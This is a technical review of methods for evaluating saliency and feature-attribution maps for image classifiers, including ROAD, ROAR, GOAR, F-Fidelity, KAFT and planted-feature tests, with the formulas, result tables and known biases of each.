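Two tests can agree because they share a bias, so higher agreement doesn't prove either is right. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one attribution method may be particularly good at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

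On Food-101, the agreement between the two orders in ROAD fell from 0.32 to −0.03 when the new fill replaced the constant one. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. The speed advantage holds on both datasets, but the evidence for consistent rankings comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

The GAN results also suggest that agreement between the two orders is a poor measure of mask leakage. The GAN hid the mask better than the neighbour-based fill did, so it should have produced more agreement if leakage were the main cause of disagreement. On CIFAR-10, its agreement was lower, at 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without, compared with 0.61 and 0.58 for the neighbour-based fill.

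Distribution shift probably explains much of why a constant fill gave almost no agreement without retraining. Leakage learned during retraining also cannot explain this result, since the original network never learned from the masks. Still, a fixed network can sometimes recognise a familiar outline. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) covered whole objects in black or grey and found that, for classes with distinctive shapes such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy fell much less than it did under a masking method that relied less on the outline.

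A better check compares ROAD with known correct answers. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds were unrelated to these six classes and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the shape's pixels are a reasonable correct answer. The study scored ten attribution methods on four networks and measured how well each test's scores tracked the similarity between the maps and the true shapes.

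They defined the ROAD score as the average difference in class probability between the two orders of removal:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\left(f(x_{\text{least},k}) - f(x_{\text{most},k})\right)$$

Here $K$ contains the levels 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and $x_{\text{least},k}$ and $x_{\text{most},k}$ are the images after removing a share $k$ of the least or most important pixels. ROAD matched the correct answers more closely than Average Drop, a common test that multiplies the image by the map and measures the loss of confidence. On ImageNet, ROAD also gave low scores to three deliberately meaningless maps, including one with random values and one that was uniform except for two pixels. The two-pixel map did well on Average Drop.

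ROAD depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a faint map to the power of one eighth, the map became bright almost everywhere, but its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. They propose ARCC, which combines ROAD with two measures that respond to the values. ARCC tracked the correct answers better than ROAD on the shapes, but the two were about equal on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with removable parts.

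### A fill that no method assumes

ROAD's fill may not match the reference an attribution method uses. Integrated Gradients often compares the image with a black one. A pixel in the middle of a white shirt can get a high score because turning the shirt black would change the output. ROAD fills that pixel from its white neighbours, which changes almost nothing. The attribution may correctly describe the effect of black pixels and still get a poor ROAD score. Scattered pixels are also easier to reconstruct than whole regions, and just blurring a map can improve its ROAD score.

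ROAD doesn't use the constant fill that RISE shares with the standard deletion test, so a good ROAD score would be more independent evidence for a RISE map than a good deletion score.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) show in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* how much the fill can matter even when it looks realistic. Without retraining the model, they compared Integrated Gradients, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and the gradient map. The table lists the methods from best to worst.

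| Replacement for removed regions | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Content generated by a diffusion model | LRP, gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradient |

Integrated Gradients is first in two of the four tests and last in the other two. The network matters as well, because a fill that is harmless for one can disrupt another. Blücher and colleagues covered random regions with the mean colour and compared two ResNet50 networks. The one trained on heavily altered images stayed confident in the correct class even when much of the image was covered, but the other did not.

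Their solution allows any fill but combines the two removal orders, subtracting the area under the curve when the most important regions are removed first from the area when the least important are removed first. This gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing regions. Wang and Wang used the same difference to score their optimised maps, and the ROAD score of Domeniconi and colleagues is built the same way. The way a test combines its results can therefore make rankings consistent, even if the fill does nothing to hide the mask.

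*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions (2024)* takes a clean image and adds a trigger pattern that controls the network's prediction. It then restores the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest to their values in the clean image, which avoids an artificial fill. Restoring pixels outside the trigger changes nothing, so the mask leaves hardly any trace. But this works only for planted triggers, because ordinary photographs have no clean version to copy from.

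### ROAD in current research

Several papers from 2026 use ROAD to check results from deletion and insertion tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion, so good scores on those tests are weak evidence. It therefore also reports ROAD results on 5,000 images, where its maps scored best for a vision transformer.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* adds ROAD on ImageNet to its ROAR test on CIFAR-10. On all three networks, its method had the largest difference between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. On ResNet18 the difference was 0.267, compared with 0.252 for Blur Integrated Gradients and 0.151 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. However, Blur Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead on two of the three networks when only the most-important-first order was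 considered. The paper describes the fill as a "fixed imputer" but also mentions random noise in it, so it is unclear whether the test used the neighbour-based fill that distinguishes ROAD.

Other papers differ in which orders they test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the noisy neighbour-based fill and removes between 10% and 90% of the pixels in both orders. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD to avoid the artefacts of deletion tests and the computation needed for retraining. It tests only the order that removes the most important pixels first, on the grounds that both orders give the same results. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also describes ROAD as consistent across the two orders. The correlation of −0.03 on Food-101 shows that this is not always true, so a paper that reports only one order may omit a different ranking produced by the other.

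ROAD has also been used on satellite images, which have more colour channels than photographs. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026) uses it to compare methods that explain how a network finds burn scars. One control multiplies a RISE map by a single importance score for each channel. This tests whether one map of locations and one list of channel scores are enough, but it does not give a ROAD score for ordinary RISE.

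## Does ROAR reward blurred maps?

ROAD's neighbour-based fill makes the mask harder to detect but doesn't change the mask's shape, which affects how much evidence a removal destroys. If a test removes scattered pixels, a retrained network can recover most of the evidence from the pixels around them, but this is much harder if the test removes a solid region. Song, Cha and Seo argue in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (first posted in 2023 and revised in June 2026 for an ICML workshop) that ROAR therefore favours blurred saliency maps, although blurring adds no information about the network.

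### Why blurring cannot add information

The argument relies on the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If we compute B from A alone, B cannot carry more information about anything else than A does.

Song and colleagues apply this to the maps for a given image $X$. Let $A$ be the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map, and $Z$ the trained network and attribution method that produced $A$. Then

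$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

Suppose two networks are equally likely to have produced the map $A$. If their maps for this image differ, $A$ carries one bit of information about which network produced it. Blurring preserves that bit if the two maps still differ and removes it if they become identical.

By the inequality, a blurred map contains no more information about the network than the original map, but it can still rank pixels much better. Suppose the correct score is 1 for every pixel in an important region and 0 elsewhere, and the map adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. A pixel inside the region then outranks one outside it 76% of the time. A Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. With the standard deviation of one pixel that Song and colleagues use, the filter reduces the noise to 28% of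 its original level. Away from the region's edges, a pixel inside then outranks one outside 99% of the time.

*Saliency strikes back* (2023) treats the fine detail in gradient maps as noise and filters it out, which improves the maps' scores on established tests. A better ROAR score after blurring could therefore mean either that the blur removed noise or that ROAR gives better scores to compact masks whatever the network does.

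### A two-feature counterexample

Song and colleagues prove that a map can lose all its information about $Z$ and still get a better ROAR score. In their example, each input has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, set by independent coin flips, and the class equals $X_1$. The attribution method gives the features scores of (2, 1) or (1, 2), depending on $Z$, and ROAR removes the feature with the higher score.

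They then replace both scores in the map with their sum and subtract a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ from the second, which always gives $(3, 3-\varepsilon)$.

| Map | Feature removed | Best retrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (2, 1) | $X_1$ | 50% |
| Original, (1, 2) | $X_2$ | 100% |
| Altered, $(3, 3-\varepsilon)$ | $X_1$ | 50% |

Retrained accuracy averages 75% over the two cases with the original map, which reveals $Z$ completely. It is 50% with the altered map, which scores better even though it reveals nothing about $Z$.

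The altered map does better than the original only because the feature it always ranks first happens to be the informative one. If we subtract $\varepsilon$ from the first score instead, ROAR always removes $X_2$, accuracy is 100%, and the altered map does worse than the original. The example therefore proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show that the failure is common.

It is also a mild failure. A network that relied on $X_2$ could only guess the class, so in the second row either the network is useless or the attribution method is wrong. If the method is wrong, a bad ROAR score is correct. Whether blurring helps on real images has to be tested.

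### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Song and colleagues first compared two ways of removing pixels that use no network. One removes pixels at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same area. They used CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in percent.

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
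|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

With half of each image removed, the rectangle lowers accuracy by 43 points more than the scattered pixels do. Neither ranking contains information about a network, so noise reduction cannot explain this gap.

The likely reason is that nearby pixels resemble one another. When a test removes half the pixels at random, only about 0.4% of the removed pixels have also lost all eight neighbours. If the test instead removes a square covering half of a 224 by 224 image, the square is 158 pixels wide, and the pixel at its centre is about 79 pixels from the nearest visible pixel.

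Position contributes too, because any rectangle that covers at least half of an image also covers its centre, where photographers usually put the bird. But the rectangle was already 29 points ahead at 30% removal, when it can miss the centre.

This exposes a weakness in the random ranking that Hooker and colleagues used as a control. The random ranking removes scattered pixels, so a method can beat it by a wide margin just by marking compact regions, even the wrong ones.

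### Blurring real maps

Next, Song and colleagues applied two simple filters to finished maps, the Gaussian filter and a maximum filter, and ran ROAR again. The maximum filter replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 by 3 square, so when ROAR removes a high-scoring pixel, it also removes that pixel's neighbours.

The experiment covered nine maps, including some baselines, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, with 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels removed. This gives 81 comparisons between a filtered map and the original, each based on average accuracy over five trials. The table shows how often filtering improved the score.

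| Test | Gaussian filter | Maximum filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

If filtering made no difference, about 40 of the 81 scores would improve by chance. The counts show the direction of the effect but not its size. Some of the differences were small, and the effect was strongest on CUB-200. The comparisons share datasets and networks, so they aren't independent.

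Grad-CAM was the exception, as filtering gave no clear result on any dataset. Its coarse maps are already smooth, so a light filter hardly changes them.

The ROAD results show that hiding the mask doesn't remove the advantage of blurring. Filling in removed pixels from their neighbours might even increase that advantage, because this method reconstructs scattered pixels better than whole regions.

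### Measuring blurriness

To measure how blurry a method's masks are, Song and colleagues use total variation, which adds up the differences between adjacent pixels. For a mask $m$, the usual formula is

$$TV(m) = \sum_{i,j} |m_{i+1,j} - m_{i,j}| + |m_{i,j+1} - m_{i,j}|$$

When every value is 0 or 1, the total variation is the number of adjacent pairs in which one pixel is removed and the other kept. If a mask removes half of a 4 by 4 image, the total variation is 24 for a checkerboard and 4 for a solid half. In a 224 by 224 image, it is about 50,000 for random pixels and 224 for a solid half.

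For each dataset and level of removal, they used maps without added blur and fitted a straight line relating the total variation of each method's masks to the model's accuracy after retraining. Methods with lower total variation had lower accuracy, and so better ROAR scores. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Share of pixels removed | SVHN | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 |
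|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The raggedness of the masks therefore predicts most of the differences in ROAR scores, without any information about the network. But this doesn't prove that the methods differ only in blurriness, since a method that correctly marks whole objects will also have smooth masks. Each line is also based on only about ten methods. The filtering experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because it changes only the map.

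Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores, but they do not advise against using ROAR. They note that the bias may take a different form in text or graphs, where features aren't arranged in a grid.

### Signs from other studies

The blur effect may help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, had such a large lead, a question Hooker and colleagues left open. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 3, −3 and 3. A signed ranking puts the middle one near the bottom and the other two near the top, which leaves a ragged mask. Squaring gives all three the same score, and averaging over noisy copies then smooths out the remaining speckle. This would explain why squaring and averaging worked so much better together than separately, but nobody has isolated the effect in the original experiments.

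Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* while testing their own method, InputIBA. InputIBA adds noise to the input and searches for the pixels that must stay clear to preserve the prediction, which produces a sharp map. In ROAR on CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, a method that searches for a smooth mask. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed the InputIBA maps, and the difference disappeared.

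A separate test on ImageNet measured how well each map's high values fell inside boxes drawn around the objects. InputIBA scored 0.476 and Grad-CAM 0.283, where higher is better. InputIBA, the sharper method, located objects more precisely, but this did not improve its ROAR score.

In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues smoothed Guided Backprop maps differently, dividing each image into about 300 superpixels and giving every pixel the average score of its superpixel. The table shows the effect on the area under the curve for ResNet50, where lower is better in both tests. In the last row, pixels are ranked by distance from the image centre.

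| Map | CUB-200: ROAR | CUB-200: deletion | Stanford Dogs: ROAR | Stanford Dogs: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.231 | 0.046 | 0.435 | 0.080 |
| SWAG | 0.173 | 0.062 | 0.320 | 0.123 |
| Distance from centre | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.393 | 0.233 |

Averaging within superpixels improved the ROAR score on both collections but worsened the deletion score. The data processing inequality still applies even though the superpixels depend on the image as well as the map, because the inequality is already conditioned on the image.

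On the dog photographs, ranking pixels by their distance from the centre of the image scored better in ROAR than Guided Backprop, although this ranking uses neither the network nor the image's content. It did not beat Guided Backprop on CUB-200, so a smooth, well-placed map doesn't always score better.

### Moving images instead of removing pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object more broadly to removing evidence pixel by pixel. In their example, a network can tell apart two images from different classes as long as at least one pixel clearly differs, so accuracy falls only after ROAR has removed every differing pixel.

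Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One method gives these pixels scores of (1, 2, 0), which match the differences, and another gives (2, 1, 0). For both methods, accuracy falls after two pixels are removed, so ROAR cannot distinguish them. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that one runs along the difference between the two images, removing that one coordinate is enough to lower accuracy.

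GOAR treats the attributions as a direction in which to move the image:

1. Compute the attribution vector $v$ for each image $x$.
2. Shift the image against that direction, to $x - v$, with a chosen strength.
3. Add a little noise and remove it with a diffusion model, which brings the image closer to realistic ones.
4. Retrain the classifier, and count the images that it has misclassified at this strength or any lower one.

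Step 3 is necessary because a retrained network can otherwise learn to recognise traces of $v$ itself, a problem similar to mask leakage. When Park and colleagues left out this step, every attribution method did worse than random vectors. The cumulative count in step 4 deals with overshooting. If two classes lie at 1 and −1, moving each by 1 towards the other merges them, but moving each by 2 swaps them, and a new network can separate them again.

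In one test, Park and colleagues used inputs with 64 features, each averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They mixed the correct attribution vector with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR's scores got worse as the noise grew, while ROAR's and ROAD's stayed the same. Each feature alone is enough to identify the class about 97% of the time, so every ranking of the features is equally good. ROAR's constant scores are therefore correct for a ranking, since the noise damages only the direction of the vector, which a ranking doesn't include.

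Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a second experiment on three tabular datasets, using models simple enough to show which features they rely on. They measured how each benchmark's scores correlated with the overlap between a method's top features and the model's. The correlations were 0.97, 0.95 and 0.66 for GOAR, but −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87 for ROAR, so ROAR tended to give better scores to methods that agreed less with the model.

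The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best under GOAR, whereas ordinary SmoothGrad was among the weakest methods in the 2019 ROAR study. GOAR may suit gradients better than Integrated Gradients because a gradient is a direction in which to move an image, while Integrated Gradients divides the output among the pixels. GOAR also needs a diffusion model for each dataset, and processing CIFAR-10 once takes three to four minutes on a graphics card.

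GOAR doesn't cut regions out of an image, so it avoids the difference between removing blocks and removing scattered pixels. But it may not treat blurred maps neutrally either. Park and colleagues warn that the diffusion model may fail to remove unrealistic changes that are smooth. A blurred map would produce smooth changes, and any traces left could help the retrained network and worsen the map's score. Park and colleagues also accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the goal is only to rank them.

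### ROAR's defence and the consequence for RISE

A solid block takes away more evidence than the same number of scattered pixels, and ROAR correctly measures this as a larger loss of accuracy in the retrained networks. For someone who wants to hide an object's class from future models, the blurred map may well be the better guide. But it is a mistake to treat the extra loss of accuracy as a sign that the blurred map is more faithful to the original network.

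A fairer comparison would match the shapes of the masks. One could compare each method with random maps blurred to the same total variation, or have every method remove patches of the same size. Poolpol and colleagues list the size of the removed pieces among the choices that affect removal tests.

RISE maps are smooth, as Petsiuk and colleagues note, so the bias should favour them, though this is inferred rather than measured. Hartley and colleagues left RISE out of their ROAR comparison because it was too slow. It took 17.5 seconds per image on ResNet50, or about 49 hours for 10,000 images, while SWAG took 0.18 seconds.

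A RISE map is a weighted sum of smooth masks, so even its sampling noise is smooth. A map made entirely of noise would still mark compact patches and could easily beat randomly chosen pixels in ROAR.

The deletion test seems to have the opposite bias. In Hartley and colleagues' results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, Guided Backprop scored 0.074 and RISE 0.124, where lower is better, although Guided Backprop can produce similar maps for trained and untrained networks. Scattered black pixels probably disrupt a network that wasn't trained on them, as Wang and Wang found for small patches. The smoothness that should help RISE in ROAR may therefore worsen its deletion score.

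A suitable control for RISE in ROAR would use the same masks but weight them with random numbers instead of the network's outputs. This would produce equally smooth maps with no information about the network, and it would not require running the network on any masked images.

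## What can be used in place of full retraining?

ROAR's retraining takes a lot of computation, and the new networks may rely on features that the explained network ignored. One alternative is to fine-tune the explained network by briefly continuing its training on damaged images. Another is to train a network on data with a planted feature that it has to use, so that researchers know what a correct map should mark.

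### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the network once, on inputs with up to 10% of the features hidden at random. These masks don't depend on the class or on any attribution method, so the copy cannot learn to predict the class from a mask's shape. The same copy can also be used to score every method.

The test then removes only as much as the copy has learned to handle. Let $n$ be the number of features in an input and $s$ the number that the map marks as important. The test chooses features at random from the top $s$ and removes

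$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

of them, where $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1 by default. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, so the limit is 102. If the map marks the top half of the image, half of those pixels would be 256, and the test removes 102 instead. It repeats this with 50 random choices and records the average fall in accuracy. A second score does the same for the features outside the top $s$, where a small fall is better.

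The limit can also help show how many features matter. Once $s$ exceeds that number, a fixed number of removals is spread over more and more irrelevant features, and the score falls. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the number can be read from the curve if the map ranks the features correctly. In tests on coloured digits that filled 10% to 25% of the image, the curves had a plateau with one end at the digit's size.

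To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took maps from an established method and added increasing amounts of noise. A good test should rank the noisier maps lower. The table gives the rank correlation between the test's ranking and this known order when the test removes the most important pixels first, with signs set so that 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is a complete reversal. SG-Squared is SmoothGrad-Squared, and all the networks are ResNets.

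| Test | CIFAR-100: SG-Squared | CIFAR-100: Grad-CAM | Tiny-ImageNet: SG-Squared | Tiny-ImageNet: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal, original network | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal, original network | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR put the Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order. Mask leakage could have caused this, because noise breaks up a mask's outline and hides the class. ROAR's preference for smooth maps should have had the opposite effect, but was evidently the weaker influence here. All four tests recovered the correct order in every case when they removed the least important pixels first.

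The third row shows that removing only some of the marked pixels already solves most of the problem. Fine-tuning and the limit on removal made a clear difference in just one of the four columns.

On time series, the results depended on the dataset. With a recurrent network that recognised human activities from sensor data, all the tests recovered the correct order. On a boiler fault detection dataset, F-Fidelity's correlation was 0.86 when the least important features were removed first, compared with 0.36 for ROAR and 0.22 for plain removal. On text, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity.

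The likely reason is that missing input reduced the text models' accuracy less. Hiding a random 10% of the pixels lowered the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%, and fine-tuning restored it to 72.97%. A recurrent text model's accuracy fell only from 82.45% to 79.82% without fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring how much accuracy drops without fine-tuning, and using a simpler test if the drop is small.

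Scoring two methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR. Each additional method adds about 550 seconds to F-Fidelity and 3,700 to ROAR. F-Fidelity needs maps only for the test images, but ROAR also needs them for the training images. With 8,000 masks per map, RISE would need 16 million runs of the network to explain the 2,000 test images used here and another 800 million to explain the 100,000 training images.

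### Does the fine-tuned copy still match the original?

Noise gives a known order only among versions of one map, so these results don't show that F-Fidelity can rank two different methods correctly. Duplicate features are also a problem. In the earlier example, A and D are identical and the original model uses only A. If fine-tuning hides one of the four features at random, A is missing a quarter of the time, and the fine-tuned copy learns to use D in those cases. Removing A then doesn't hurt the copy's performance, so a faithful map scores zero, as it can in ROAR.

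Zheng and colleagues checked how often the copy and the original make the same predictions. Agreement fell as $\beta$ rose, and they chose 10% as a compromise. But this check would not detect the problem with A and D, because both models are right on every intact input.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid the mismatch by computing attribution maps for the fine-tuned network itself. They fine-tune it on ImageNet with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images. To test a map, they divide each image into 16 patches, delete one at a time, and record how much the class logit drops. The score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch.

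Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 this way took about seven hours and changed its accuracy on intact images only slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. Hesse and colleagues used the test on 23 attribution methods, including RISE, and found that signed attributions often scored better than absolute values. Because the test deletes only one patch at a time, methods get no credit for finding evidence that appears twice in an image. The results also describe the fine-tuned network, so they are most useful to someone willing to deploy it instead of the original.

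### Keeping the top pixels and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues' test, keep and fine-tune (KAFT), keeps the highest-ranked pixels in each image, as KAR does, but fine-tunes the explained network on 20% of the training images. KAFT-C, a version that needs less computation, updates only the last layer and uses 10% of the images. If the kept pixels are the ones the network relies on, the frozen layers should still extract useful patterns, and the updated last layer should be able to classify them.

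Cai and colleagues report that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than full retraining, assuming it uses a tenth of the images and makes a tenth of the passes through them. In their small experiments, KAFT-C also used a tenth of the images, but it made 10 passes where full training made 30, 80 or 300, so it processed 30, 80 or 300 times fewer images in total. It reduces the time spent computing saliency maps by at most a factor of ten, which matters more for a slow method such as RISE.

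Fine-tuning is faster than full retraining but recovers less accuracy. With a random 90% of the pixels removed from CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 63.34% after full retraining, 42.17% after fine-tuning the whole network and 19.12% after fine-tuning only the last layer. Random guessing gives 10%. Shorter training on fewer images explains part of the difference, but frozen layers also cannot adapt to the damaged images. KAFT-C therefore stays closer to the original network but leaves much of the distribution shift uncorrected.

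All three versions of the keep test ranked Integrated Gradients first, SmoothGrad second and the plain gradient third on each of the small datasets. For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues paired KAFT-C with a removal test that also fine-tunes only the last layer. The removal test ranks pixels by magnitude, which avoids the sign issue. The table gives accuracy in percent when each test removes 40% of the pixels. Swin-T is a vision transformer.

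| Method | ResNet50: lowest-ranked removed (higher is better) | ResNet50: largest magnitudes removed (lower is better) | Swin-T: lowest-ranked removed | Swin-T: largest magnitudes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 43.27 | 51.62 | 51.62 |
| Gradient | 36.37 | 32.74 | 49.65 | 54.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 43.77 | 29.82 |
| Gradient × input | 46.20 | 29.21 | 55.90 | 53.51 |
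| Integrated Gradients | 51.89 | 25.72 | 57.39 | 54.91 |
| Expected Gradients | 51.13 | 25.17 | 67.75 | 50.36 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.55 | 22.26 | 69.33 | 38.52 |

SmoothGrad is the worst method in both keep columns and one of the two best in both removal columns. Its large values evidently mark useful pixels, but their signs don't identify the pixels that support the class.

Integrated Gradients works well on the ResNet50 but gives mixed results on Swin-T, where it beats random by 5.8 points in the keep test but does worse than random in the removal test. The keep-test lead is far larger than the roughly 0.1-point variation between runs.

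Cai and colleagues suggest two causes for the poor results of Integrated Gradients on Swin-T. The model's output may barely change along most of the path from the reference image to the real one, so most of the sampled gradients carry little information. Gradient × input uses a single point on that path and gives similar results, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the effects of interacting features may cancel along a straight path. Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the points on the path, which in effect averages over many paths, and it does much better on Swin-T. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

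### Planting a feature that the network must use

Fine-tuning still leaves researchers without an answer key. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, create one by changing the training data in two steps:

1. Replace the labels of a two-class dataset with coin flips, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts the label.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.

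A network that doesn't use the artefact can now do no better than chance, so one that reaches 95% accuracy on new images must be using it. The first step matters because a network may not use a planted cue if the original content is enough to predict the label. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier test, which paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and treated the background as the correct answer. A network could learn that dataset from the animals alone.

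The correct region must also include places where an artefact could have appeared. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network can classify an image as negative from the empty space at the top, so a map that marks this space is right. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the correct region every area that either class's artefact could change.

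Researchers trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species, on images altered with five kinds of artefact: blurring, brightness changes, hue shifts, pixel noise and watermarks. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of total absolute attribution that fell in the correct region. This share should be close to 100%.

None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they may mislead users about why a network gave a negative answer. More visible artefacts didn't consistently get more attribution, except with SHAP on watermarks.

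This score would underrate ordinary RISE maps because RISE adds a constant to every pixel, so such a test should use the debiased version.

Zhou and colleagues also tested text models. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The model classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, but its attention weights, which some researchers read as attributions, gave the articles only 8.6% of the total, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

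### From planted features to natural ones

When labels are assigned by coin flip, a planted watermark is the network's only useful cue, so an attribution method that finds it may still fail on ordinary photographs. If the labels keep some connection to the original content, the network can use both sources, and the correct attribution is known less exactly. For example, if each label has a 70% chance of staying correct, the Shapley calculation of Zhou and colleagues puts the watermark's correct share of the credit anywhere from 80% to 100% for a perfectly accurate network.

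SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of artefact, so results for one artefact didn't reliably carry over to another. Researchers can also plant only artefacts they have thought of, while people use attribution partly to find cues that nobody expected.

Failure is more informative than success, because if a method misses the only cue that a network can use, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis, which involves training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the chosen method finds it.

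### How far do the tests agree?

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues tested removal without retraining on artificial time series in which they had planted a short signal, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position. The signal was stronger or longer in one class than in the other. They scored three attribution methods on two kinds of network, once by removing time steps and once by checking whether the attribution map marked the signal. The two scores correlated only weakly and often differed on which class had the better maps.

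The design of the data may explain some of this. Removing a strong signal makes the series look more like the class with the weak signal, but removing a weak signal leaves it looking like the same class, so the prediction may not change even if the map is correct.

Removal-type tests don't always agree with each other. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, found strong correlations among five measures of faithfulness, including AOPC, while two other measures were unrelated to the rest. The five may agree only because they share assumptions.

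*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests explanations by building a new predictor from them and measuring how well it works on unseen data. Within the same dataset, model and data split, its ranking of four methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with the ranking from faithfulness correlation, a metric that compares attributions with the effects of random removals. The average correlation with infidelity, a related error measure, was 0.43, but it fell to 0.12 when the study pooled all the datasets and models. A pooled correlation can therefore hide agreement about how methods rank on a single dataset and model, which is the comparison a user needs when choosing a method.

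Even when the correct answer is known, different ways of scoring maps against it can disagree. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) ranked several versions of the correct answer by how well each method's maps matched them. The order changed between "soft" and "hard" measures of the match, and the Kendall correlation between the two orders was at most 0.67 on any dataset, where 1 means identical orders.

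The tests differ in what they keep fixed, so some disagreement is to be expected:

| Test | What stays fixed | Cost | Known error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The original network | Repeated runs on test images | Unfamiliar fill can lower the output even if no evidence is lost |
| ROAR | The network's design and training procedure | New networks for each method and level, and maps for all training images | New networks can use duplicate features; mask leakage; advantage for blurred maps |
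| Keep-and-retrain | The network's design and training procedure | Same as ROAR | Mask leakage improves scores; weak rankings can still keep enough evidence |
| ROAD | The original network | Repeated runs on test images, plus filling the gaps | Heavily altered images are still unfamiliar; advantage for blurred maps |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy for all methods | One fine-tuning, then repeated runs on test images | The copy can learn to use duplicate features |
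| KAFT-C | Every layer except the last | About 1% of retraining, for each method and level | Frozen layers still receive unfamiliar images |
| Planted features | A known cue that the network must use | A new network for each planted cue, and maps for test images | Results may not apply to natural cues |

For a network already in use, deletion and ROAD have the advantage of testing that exact network. A planted-feature test is a sensible first check on the attribution method.

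### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions. They advise using several tests and reporting where their results disagree. Readers also need to know which choices were made in a removal test, because those choices can change the ranking of methods.

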